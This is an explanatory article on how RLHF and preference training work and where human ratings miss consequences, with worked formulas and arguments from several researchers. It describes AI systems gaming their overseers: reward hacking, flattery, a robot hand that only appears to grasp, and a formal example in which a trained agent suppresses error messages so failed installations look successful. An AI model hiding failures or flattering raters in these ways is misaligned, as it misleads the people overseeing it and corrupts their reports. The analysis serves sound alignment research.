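# Limits of human feedback for teaching language models about long-run and adversarial outcomes

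## How ratings of single replies train a language model

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous collection of writing to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting base model can continue almost any passage but isn't especially good at answering questions. In the next stage, preference training, people or an AI system standing in for them judge the model's replies, and the developers adjust the model to produce more replies like those rated higher. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn its base model GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

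A rater usually judges a single reply before anyone has acted on it. Much of what people care about happens later, when the user follows the advice or sends the letter and somebody else responds. Whether training can teach a model anything about those later events depends on whether and where information about them enters the training procedure.

### From comparisons to a score

The standard method comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Contractors wrote answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate about 13,000 of these examples. The resulting model produced replies that at least attempted the task in the prompt. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), this model wrote two or more replies to the same prompt, and a rater picked the one they preferred. A second model learned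 to predict the raters' choices, and the language model was trained to write replies that the second model predicted raters would prefer.

That second model is the reward model. To fit it, developers assume that each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that raters choose the higher-scoring reply more often, though not always. The Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952, makes the assumption exact:

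$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater who sees prompt $x$ prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$. On the right, $r_1$ and $r_2$ stand for the replies' hidden scores, $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$. The probability depends only on the gap between these scores. It is 50% when they are equal, 73% when $r_1$ is one point higher, and 95% when $r_1$ is three points higher. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, likened the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

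Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the raters' actual choices. For a comparison with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so it is largest when the model scores the losing reply far above the winning one. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted individual choices with about 72% accuracy for raters whose data was used in training and about 70% for other raters. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so there was little room to improve.

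Scores learned from comparisons have no fixed zero point. Adding ten points to the score of every possible reply to a prompt leaves each Bradley-Terry probability unchanged, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that it doesn't change the best model under the training objective either. A comparison therefore doesn't show whether either reply was good, and one of two pieces of advice will still be preferred even if both would end badly.

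### From a score to a model

The language model now trains to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting away from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over replies, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The first term is the average reward over prompts from a dataset $D$ and the replies that $\pi$ gives to them. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over replies from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they become more different. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this difference is penalized relative to the reward. Ouyang and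 colleagues used 0.02, though the effect of that value depends on the scale of the rewards.

There are two reasons for the penalty. The first is that the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from, so a language model that moves far from that text can get high scores for replies no rater would like, which is called reward hacking. The second reason would apply even if the reward model were perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising reward alone puts all probability on the single best-scoring text, which destroys the variety that makes a language model useful.

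The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The new probability of each reply is the starting model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$, the sum of those products over all replies, so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a user asks whether to leave a salaried job and open a bakery, and only two replies are possible. Reply A is a question about savings and rent, and reply B is warm encouragement. The starting model gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. The reward model scores A at 1 and B at 2, which by the Bradley-Terry formula means that raters prefer B in 73% of comparisons. With $\beta = 0.5$, A has weight $0.8 \times e^{2} = 5.91$ and B has weight $0.2 \times e^{4} = 10.92$. Their sum is 16.83, so the trained model gives A 35% of the time and B 65%.

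| Model | Share of A | Share of B | Average reward | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80% | 20% | 1.20 | 0.00 | 1.20 |
| Solution | 35% | 65% | 1.65 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| Always B | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

Always giving the encouraging reply earns the most reward, but at this $\beta$ the penalty cancels the gain. With a smaller $\beta$, the solution moves closer to "always B". The calculation doesn't include whether the bakery survives. That could only have entered through the 73%, if raters imagined the business failing and let that influence their choice.

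Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as evidence. On this interpretation, preference training reweights replies the model could already produce. A shrewd reply that the starting model almost never produces needs a very large reward to become common, and it gets one only if raters recognise how shrewd it is.

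The method works well by the measure it trains on. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But that result also comes from ratings, and nobody followed up what users did with the replies. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, which aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. It directly adjusts the language model's probabilities on the compared replies.

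### One action, one score

Reinforcement learning is ordinarily about sequences of decisions. At each step $t$ an agent finds itself in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward, and the action helps to determine the next state. The agent's goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is a discount on later rewards. A move that earns nothing now can still be the best one because of the states it leads to. Sacrificing a chess piece is the familiar case.

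In RLHF, an episode usually consists of one prompt (the state), one whole reply (the action) and one score from the reward model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says there are no state transitions, because prompts come from a dataset and the reply to one does not influence which comes next. Theorists call this a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because a gambler sees some information (the context), pulls one arm, collects the payout and starts afresh. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) states the assumption formally, with each prompt drawn independently from a fixed distribution. So if a reply leaves a user misinformed and they ask a worse question next week because of it, no later score in the training run falls as a result.

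Descriptions of RLHF differ on whether the model's action is a whole reply or a single token. Language models write one token at a time, and common RLHF algorithms update them token by token, with each token as an action and the text so far as the state. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) calls it a contradiction to learn the reward for the reply as a whole, as in a bandit problem, and then optimise it as in a sequential one. But even in the token-level picture, the later states are only longer pieces of the same reply and never include the user's response.

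The bandit simplification is sometimes harmless. *COBALT* (2026), a method for training models to write code over several attempts, treats each attempt as a separate bandit problem, with the earlier programs and their test results as context. It justifies this on the grounds that a model can recover from a bad program in one step, by writing a correct one on the next attempt. Mistakes in many conversations can be corrected the same way, but a better reply can't fix a letter that the user has already mailed.

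The method began with agents that controlled simulated robots or played Atari video games, in 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences and then compared pairs of video clips. Each clip lasted between one and two seconds, and a typical pair took three to five seconds to compare. The reward model scored every moment of behaviour, and the Bradley-Terry formula compared the *sums* of those scores over the two clips. The agent then trained to maximise total predicted reward over time.

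Those raters saw only two seconds of behaviour, so they looked no further ahead than today's raters do. The simulator made long-run consequences count. It kept running after each action, so an early stumble led to a fall, and the low scores for lying on the ground counted against the stumble. Raters only had to recognise a good or bad moment, and the algorithm linked it to the earlier actions that led there. When researchers applied the method to language, they kept the comparisons but had no simulator, because nothing comparable existed for a user's life after a chat ends. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes how raters chose among four completions of a text in 2019 and then compared pairs of summaries, before the method was extended to general question answering and chat.

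### What raters do

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing them with a screening test. A contractor saw a prompt that someone else had written and four to nine replies to it. The contractor gave each reply an overall quality score from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (does it follow the instruction, does it give harmful advice, does it contain violence) and then ranked the replies from best to worst. Ranking was an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs.

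The instructions called for replies that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but put truth and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. For borderline cases, the guidance for those evaluations suggested that raters ask which reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help with the task. When two replies were about equally helpful, raters were to ask which was more likely to harm the end user. Instructions like these produce foresight ratings, which are only as good as the raters' guesses about what a reply will lead to.

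For a while early on, OpenAI's raters also marked whether each reply was "potentially harmful". The team dropped the question because it "required too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used", and replaced it with narrower ones that raters could answer from the text alone, such as whether a reply denigrates a protected group. This is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it shifts the ratings away from a reply's consequences and towards features of its text.

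According to Lambert, developers now buy comparisons from specialist vendors under contracts that come with long instruction documents, and even a small contract costs about half a million dollars. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one reply on a five-point or eight-point scale, which developers then commonly reduce to a winner and a loser. In a conversation with several turns, the preference normally covers only the final reply, although some developers collect one at every turn or train on whole conversations. Cost also favors short exchanges. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers with a fixed budget must choose between collecting good-quality feedback efficiently and including long conversations.

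User feedback is a different signal from paid ratings. Chat products show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some occasionally have users choose the better of two replies. Companies may train on these clicks or only use them to compare models. Paid raters follow instructions and can take a detached view, but they have no use for the answer, while users know why they asked and may eventually learn how things turned out. But the buttons sit beside the reply, so most clicks probably record the first impression of someone who has no instructions and may simply have enjoyed being agreed with. Lambert mentions a similar open question about paid work, which is whether the person who wrote a prompt should also rate the replies, given the risk of rewarding flattery.

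Some of the preference data now comes from AI raters, which are language models that compare replies using a rubric written by people. The share of AI-rated data used to train the leading models is not public.

### What current training adds

Preference training is now one of several stages. The largest addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. Lambert describes how its share of training has grown. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs, then a small final run on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on checkable reasoning problems, continuing until performance stopped improving, and used preference reward models near the end to refine its general behaviour. In 2026, several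 developers train separate specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning in its own field, and then combine their skills in one model.

Written principles are the other addition, and they influence training partly through AI raters. Rafailov and colleagues described in 2023 how people write a rubric for a quality such as harmlessness and a language model applies it to far more replies than people could read. This makes the standard explicit and consistent. But an AI rater, like a person, sees only the reply and has to predict its consequences.

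Checkable rewards differ more from human ratings, because the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. They work when a program can check the result during training. No such program exists for career advice or a message to an estranged brother, so training for those relies on ratings.

### Outcomes that a rating can miss

Sometimes a rater has to judge a reply before its outcome has happened. Suppose a gardener asks in October how deep to plant tulip bulbs, and a rater compares two confident answers that afternoon. Nothing is being hidden from the rater, but even careful reading can't reveal whether the bulbs will come up in April. Knowledge of gardening would help the rater predict the result. Otherwise, the remedy is to wait for the consequences or simulate them, then collect a hindsight rating.

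**The outcome has already happened, but the rater cannot see it.** An assistant with access to someone's computer reports that it has copied the holiday photos to a backup drive and deleted the originals. The copy failed, but the rater reads a clear, polite report and approves it. Waiting would not reveal the failure, but opening the drive would. Researchers call this partial observability. Casper and colleagues give an example from robotics, in which raters watched flat video of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, where it looked as though it was grasping. They add that a rater short of time or attention is in much the same position as one who cannot see, and later experiments have tested this comparison.

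**The outcome depends on how another party reacts.** Suppose a buyer asks for help with an opening offer on a used car. A low offer may save a thousand dollars with a seller who needs cash by Friday, but end the conversation with one who has three other interested buyers. A reward model has to give the offer a single score, which depends on an implicit assumption about the seller. Rating the offer after the outcome is known helps less than it would for advice on planting tulips, because one seller's reaction is weak evidence of how the next will react. Sellers, unlike tulips, also adapt to the advice. If a popular assistant recommends the same opening offer to every buyer, dealers will come to expect it and raise their asking prices, so advice that deserved its high rating stops working because so many people follow it.

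## The argument that ratings given in advance miss consequences

Some critics think these gaps are serious enough that developers should stop relying on ratings given in advance. David Silver, who led the team that built the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, argued this in 2025. Ankit Maloo, who works on reinforcement learning for AI agents, made a rather different argument in February 2026. Both arguments are essays that offer reasons and examples but no new experiments.

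### A ceiling on what raters can teach

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges an agent's proposal before anyone has tried it. They argue that this usually limits the agent's performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that its raters don't appreciate. They want "grounded" rewards instead, which come from the environment after the agent has acted. A health assistant might learn from the user's resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results.

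Silver and Sutton give the example of a cake. An expert could read an assistant's recipe and predict how the cake will turn out (a foresight rating), or the user could bake it, eat it and report whether it was tasty (a hindsight rating). Silver and Sutton count the user's report as grounded, so they object only to the timing of human judgement. Suppose the recipe is for a chocolate cake with a cup of mayonnaise. Mayonnaise is mostly oil and egg, so the cake may well be good, but an expert unfamiliar with the idea could rate it poorly. An assistant that learned from such ratings would stop suggesting the recipe, and nobody would find out whether the cake was good.

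The evidence in the essay comes mostly from mathematics and games. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program from Google DeepMind, started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaZero found new strategies for chess and Go by playing against itself. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had used Go to make a similar point in August 2024, The Decoder reported in *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's secret ingredient may be holding back LLM capabilities*. He imagined training AlphaGo by RLHF, with people comparing board positions and a reward model learning their "vibe check" from about 100,000 comparisons. Such a program would learn to reach positions that look good to people, whether or not they lead to a win.

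These cases show that an agent can overtake its human judges when a program can score the result. They are weaker evidence about what people usually ask chatbots to do. Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, asks how anyone would give an objective reward for summarizing an article or telling a joke. The same difficulty first led researchers to use human judgement. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that answering emails or running a business, unlike playing an Atari game, doesn't come with a score. Silver and Sutton expect the difficulty to shrink as agents gain access to more of the world's measurements. Silver has since started a company to build an agent that learns endlessly in this way, according to *Learning from experience* (2026).

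### A message that somebody has to answer

In *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models*, Ankit Maloo imagines someone three weeks into a new job who needs Priya, the overloaded lead designer, to review some mockups. ChatGPT drafts a polite message asking her to look at the files when she has a moment and saying there is no rush. A friend who works in finance thinks the draft is perfect.

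A coworker with three years at the company advises against sending it. Priya sorts her requests by urgency, so she will put one marked "no rush" below fifteen others with deadlines. She also can't tell whether "take a look" means ten minutes or two hours. The coworker suggests asking for 15 minutes before Friday to discuss a specific navigation problem that is holding up the work.

Maloo thinks that raters in preference training, like the friend, approve a text without working out how its recipient will respond. Models therefore learn to sound polite, balanced and cooperative, which can be a disadvantage in a negotiation, where the other side looks for weakness. He compares them with Pluribus, a poker program that calculated how it would play every hand it might be holding and then balanced its bets so that opponents couldn't infer its cards. He expects a preference-trained negotiator to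 be much easier to read, and easier to exploit with bluffs and extreme opening offers. He proposes training models among other agents that react and adapt, and scoring what happens, such as whether Priya did the review.

But nobody sent Priya either message. Maloo invented both the draft and her reaction, so the story illustrates how a rating could go wrong but isn't evidence of how often that happens. Some of his claims about models also look too strong. He writes that a model in a negotiation doesn't notice when the other side is testing it, yet the model reads every message, including the tests. Researchers can measure whether it responds to them sensibly.

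The two essays also differ on the source of the problem. Silver and Sutton worry about a good strategy that no human rater would recognize. In Maloo's story, a human recognizes the better message immediately, and the problem is that the newcomer might have asked only the friend.

### The premises

Both essays depend on roughly these premises:

1. What makes a reply good or bad is what follows from it.
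2. The rater judges the reply before that happens.
3. The rater's forecast is often wrong, or the reply itself can sway it.
4. Preference training can teach only the distinctions that ratings make.

Together they imply that a model will learn to write replies that look likely to turn out well, whether or not they do.

The premise that worth lies in consequences fits the message to Priya but fits other replies less well. A translation is accurate or inaccurate whatever the reader does with it, and a made-up stock tip doesn't become good advice because the price rises. Even where consequences are what matters, a single outcome can be a poor guide, and knowing the outcome doesn't guarantee a useful rating. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 experiments with video clips, gives an example in *Approval directed agents* (2014). An agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it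 thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It believes its rater knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If the rater gives 1 to the better action and 0 to the other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives.

The rater's knowledge was perfect, but the scores don't reflect that a needless detour wastes a few minutes while a collapse kills somebody. Scores of 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for a detour and −1,000 for a collapse would fix this. Driving then has an expected score of $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1000) = -9.01$, so the agent takes the detour. Hindsight comparisons that record only a winner have the same weakness, because driving wins whenever the bridge holds, which is 99 times in 100.

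The premise about timing accurately describes ordinary practice, but developers can change that practice. They can run a program before asking for a rating, or ask a user a week later how things went. But they can't wait for every consequence. Maloo concedes in a footnote that nobody knows whether an email was right until the negotiation closes, and Silver and Sutton note that a drug trial can't finish overnight. Someone who eats the cake can rate it within hours, but that rating doesn't measure what a daily slice does to the heart over twenty years. Whenever developers collect the reward, someone still has to forecast the consequences that come later.

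The formulas for preference training make the last premise more exact. Suppose that a share $p$ of raters prefer reply $A$ to reply $B$. Under the Bradley-Terry model the gap between their scores is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and putting that gap into the solution of the training objective gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

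Let $A$ be the polite message to Priya and $B$ the direct one, and suppose the starting model writes them equally often. If 75% of raters agree with the friend in finance and $\beta$ is 0.5, the trained model writes the polite message $3^2 = 9$ times as often as the direct one. As in the bakery example, the calculation doesn't include the outcome, and hiring more raters of the same kind would only make the estimate of 75% more precise. But if the raters had worked with Priya and 75% of them preferred the direct message, the same formula would favor the direct message 9 to 1.

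When raters split evenly, the last factor equals one and the starting model's odds don't change. What that model learned about how people respond therefore still guides its choice when raters are indifferent, but the ratings outweigh it when raters share a mistake. The formula also treats one pair of replies in isolation, while a real reward model generalizes. From ratings of other messages, it might learn that specific requests get answers, or that politeness always works. Training can therefore teach something, right or wrong, about cases nobody rated, so the premise is too strong as it stands.

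### Forecasts depend on the forecaster

The argument depends mostly on the premise that raters forecast badly, and Maloo's own example counts partly against that premise. Neither the coworker nor the friend has seen the result of the new message, so the coworker's advice is also a foresight rating. It's a good one because she has spent three years watching how Priya answers people. Her rating already draws on past outcomes, which suggests looking for better-informed raters before giving up on ratings.

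That lesson has practical limits, since developers can't hire raters who work with the people in every prompt. A contract rater knows only what the prompt and replies reveal about the office. Users can sometimes supply the missing context. If the prompt had mentioned that Priya is swamped and works by deadline, the friend in finance might well have chosen the direct message too.

Raters' experience also helps less when they judge something new, and Silver and Sutton's version of the argument is stronger in those cases. They imagine training an agent on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, when people might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits and experts would presumably have approved. People moved on from such explanations by testing them against the world, which an agent that learns only from human approval can't do.

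Bad forecasts do more damage when raters make the same mistake. Random errors pull $p$ towards 50%, which weakens the training signal but leaves its direction correct, whereas a shared error can reverse it. Agreement among raters doesn't show which kind of error is present, since a group of friends who work in finance would agree about the message to Priya.

The most worrying errors that raters share are those caused by the reply itself. If raters find a confident tone reassuring, training makes the model sound confident more often, whether or not the confidence is justified. Using expert raters may offer limited protection, because continued training keeps pushing the model toward whatever replies they still overrate.

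### What the model has already read

Besides ratings, a language model has another source of information about consequences in its original training text, which includes accident reports, court judgments, memoirs and forum threads where people come back to describe what happened. *Approval directed agents* observed in 2014 that there is far more data about what leads to what than about what a particular user approves of.

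Maloo replies that text is only "the residue of action". An investor who publishes a thesis leaves out the size of the position, the timing and what they would do tomorrow if it proved wrong. This is a good point about trading, where a method can stop paying once everyone knows it. It's less convincing about office messages, because people write a great deal about how to get busy colleagues to reply, including in Maloo's essay.

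A model could also be able to predict how Priya would react and still write the polite message, because raters rewarded politeness. Bad advice from a chatbot could therefore mean either that the training text lacked the relevant knowledge or that preference training trained the model not to use it. Researchers can only tell which by testing the same model before and after preference training.

### Chess, poker and ordinary work

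Maloo uses chess and poker to distinguish the jobs that language models will do well from those they won't. In chess both players see the whole board, so a strong player can look for the best move without modeling the opponent's mind in detail. In poker each player hides cards and tries to work out what the other believes. He compares coding, mathematics, translation and invoice matching to chess, and negotiation and litigation to poker. He adds that many jobs have a chess-like technical core but also require poker-like guesses about other people, as when a software engineer has to guess what a client actually wants.

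Some tasks are harder to sort than they look. Invoice matching is closed clerical work unless a fraudster designs an invoice to pass the check. Code for a login page can pass every test its programmer thought of and still let an attacker in. The message to Priya, Maloo's main example, isn't much like poker, because she would gain nothing from the newcomer's failure. The newcomer simply can't see her workload and habits.

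The contrast combines hidden information with opposed interests but leaves out whether training can score the result. This omission matters because poker is supposed to represent the hard cases, yet a poker program can play millions of hands and count its winnings after each one. Pluribus became excellent at poker, and Silver and Sutton list poker and Stratego among the games that programs mastered by playing themselves.

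| Task | Hidden information | Opposed interests | Can training score the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | No | No | Yes |
| Chess | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code for a login page | Yes | Yes, with attackers | Partly, with tests and simulated attacks |
| Message to Priya | Yes | Hardly | Only after a delay, or with a simulated Priya |
| Salary negotiation | Yes | Partly | Only after a delay, or with a simulated employer |

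The last column is probably a better predictor of where ratings fall short than resemblance to chess or poker. Simulation could cover many more tasks, but a model that learns to persuade a simulated employer learns about real employers only to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

### The case for rewarding forecasts

Christiano accepted that human judgment can limit an agent's performance long before Silver and Sutton described such a limit. *Approval directed agents* proposes an agent, Arthur, who takes whichever action a human overseer, Hugh, would rate highest after considering it at length. Christiano concedes that this isn't optimal, since in chess Arthur should play good moves rather than moves Hugh thinks are good. Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions.

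But Christiano thinks Hugh's ability can be extended. Hugh could spend hours on a choice that Arthur makes in a second, and could use assistants, computers or hindsight. He could also rate small steps, such as which lines of play to explore, instead of the final move. Hugh's ability would still limit Arthur's, but Christiano expects milder failures in return. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur becomes half-hearted, whereas an agent with the wrong goal works against its user and has a reason to hide it. That conjecture about hypothetical agents now looks somewhat optimistic, because language models trained on ratings have learned to flatter.

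In a 2023 retrospective on his RLHF work, Christiano again lists the difficulty of judging consequences first among the problems he expects. He still thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is for people to judge actions by the results they foresee. He worked on RLHF partly as groundwork for harder methods in which AI systems help people judge, so he treats bad forecasts as a reason to improve human judgment. He leaves open whether the approach breaks down before or after AI has transformed society.

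Some researchers would reward forecasts even where outcomes are available. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose that an agent choose each action to maximize

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much action $a$, taken in situation $s$, improves future prospects. The estimate may come from months of research, but it mustn't use what actually happened after the agent acted. An agent that learns from final results can find a sequence of steps that scores well for reasons nobody understands, such as writing very easy tests and then code that passes them. Under MONA the early steps earn nothing extra for making later scores easier to get. The agent makes long-term plans only as far as the overseer can see their point. In small test environments, Farquhar and colleagues found that even a rather inaccurate forecast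 could be good enough.

MONA has the drawback Silver and Sutton complain of, which is that it can miss good strategies that human raters don't recognize. Experts first took AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the champion Lee Sedol for a blunder and later called it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would probably never have found it. AlphaGo could safely learn such a move because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the measure of success may be wrong, a plan that no expert understands could be a discovery or a way of gaming the measure, and the score will be high in both cases. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, and it doesn't prevent flattery, which takes only a single reply.

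### Rewards from the environment can also be wrong

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motives, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful agents will probably learn mainly from experience, but he objects to their account of the goals those agents would have. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could ask an assistant to "improve my fitness" and a neural network would turn this into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. Byrnes points out that a sufficiently capable agent could raise those numbers most effectively by forcing the user to exercise under threat, which no user would want even though the reward is grounded in real measurements.

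Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this. They propose that user feedback adjust the reward over time, so that people can correct a bad choice of signals before it does serious harm, though they admit there is no guarantee. Byrnes thinks this fails for two reasons. First, choosing signals more cleverly doesn't help if every available combination leads a powerful agent to behave badly. Second, correction after the fact works only on agents that can't foresee and avoid it. He still believes a good solution probably exists, since human social instincts lead many people to care about others. In a later follow-up, *Reward Function Design*, he reports some progress on the underlying principle but no full answer.

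His objection is about future agents far more capable than a chatbot, and it rests on reasoning rather than experiments. It undermines the inference that because ratings miss consequences, we should reward measured outcomes, but it doesn't support advance ratings, which could miss the same consequences. A milder version applies today, since an AI language tutor rewarded for exam results might drill past papers, and its students could pass without being able to order lunch in the language.

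### What evidence has to decide

Part of the dispute doesn't need experiments. No rating can reflect a fact that had no influence on the rater, and proofs about hidden states make the implications precise. How far a reply's worth lies in its results is partly a question of values. The remaining disagreements are empirical:

- **How often do raters change their minds after seeing what happened, and in which direction?** Rare or random reversals would make the problem small. Frequent reversals against the more reassuring reply would support the critics.
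- **Do better conditions help?** If extra time, information or experience removes most of the errors, Christiano's plan of improving the judge looks promising. If experts with plenty of time still prefer replies that turn out badly, Silver and Sutton's ceiling is a better description.
- **Does training make the ratings less accurate?** Raters may judge a model's early replies well and then do worse on replies that have been through more preference training.
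- **Do models get worse at anticipating other people?** Maloo's view implies that preference training can hurt in strategic settings. A fair test has to compare a base model with its own preference-trained version, because different models differ in too many other ways.
- **Do outcome rewards produce better results outside games?** Experiments need to check the results that people care about as well as the score used in training, since an agent that games its reward will also show a rising score.

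## Formal results on hidden states and adaptive opponents

Raters can't penalize a failure they never find out about. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what preference training does in that situation. In their model, an agent with access to the whole computer carries out a task such as installing software, and a rater afterward sees only the log. The rater forms a belief about what happened and prefers whichever of two logs looks better under that belief.

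### True and apparent returns

Let $s$ be the full sequence of events and $O(s)$ the log it produces. The true return $G(s)$ is the total reward for that sequence, or what the rater would think of it if they knew everything. Let $B(s' \mid o)$ be the probability that the rater gives to events $s'$ after reading log $o$. The apparent return is the average of the true returns under this belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

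The rater chooses between logs by the Bradley-Terry formula, but with apparent returns in place of true ones. The developers fit a reward model to these choices, assuming that the rater saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant, and the agent then trains to maximize $G_{\text{obs}}$.

The rater can be wrong in either direction, so Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

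$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one −1. The installer prints nothing when it succeeds, and the agent can suppress the error message when it fails. A rater who sees no error message believes with probability 0.8 that the installation worked, so silence has an apparent return of $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6$. The agent can also print a long log that proves success, but this lowers the return by 0.2 because the rater would rather not read it.

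| What happened | What the rater sees | True return | Apparent return | Rater's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, no log | Nothing | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 too low |
| Success, long log | Proof of success | 0.8 | 0.8 | None |
| Failure, message shown | An error | −1 | −1 | None |
| Failure, message suppressed | Nothing | −1 | 0.6 | 1.6 too high |

Training on these ratings favors hiding the error message after a failure, because silence is rated 0.6 and a visible error is rated −1. After a success, it favors the long log, which is rated 0.8 while silence is rated 0.6, even though a silent success has a higher true value.

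### The theorem

Lang and colleagues name these two behaviors and define them by comparing the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) with the truly best policy. Let $J$ be a policy's average true return, $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average apparent return, and $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$ its average errors.

- **Deceptive inflation** means that the policy has a higher $\bar{E}^+$ than the best policy and also a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It looks better partly because the rater overrates it more.
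- **Overjustification** means that the policy has a lower $\bar{E}^-$ than the best policy but also a lower $J$. It corrects the rater's doubts at a price that isn't worth paying. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that a policy with the highest apparent return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if it isn't truly optimal and the truly best policy doesn't also have the highest apparent return.

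The proof is short. For any sequence of events, $E^+ - E^-$ equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$, because one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging over everything a policy $\pi$ does gives

$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so its right side is larger. Its left side must be larger too, which means the trained policy leads to more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy.

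Suppose half of all installations in the example succeed. The best policy stays silent after a success and shows the error after a failure. Its true average is 0, but it appears to the rater to be −0.2. The trained policy prints the long log after a success and suppresses the error after a failure, for a true average of −0.1 and an apparent average of 0.7. Compared with the best policy, it raises average overestimation from 0 to 0.8 and lowers average underestimation from 0.2 to 0, so it shows both problems.

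The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log. It also assumes that the rater weighs possibilities by their probability and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula. Real people don't do this, but Lang and colleagues expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. The rater's belief about a given log must stay the same whatever policy the agent has learned. Finally, the theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and an agent that fully maximizes the apparent return, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Lang and colleagues argue that the same problems affect direct preference optimization.

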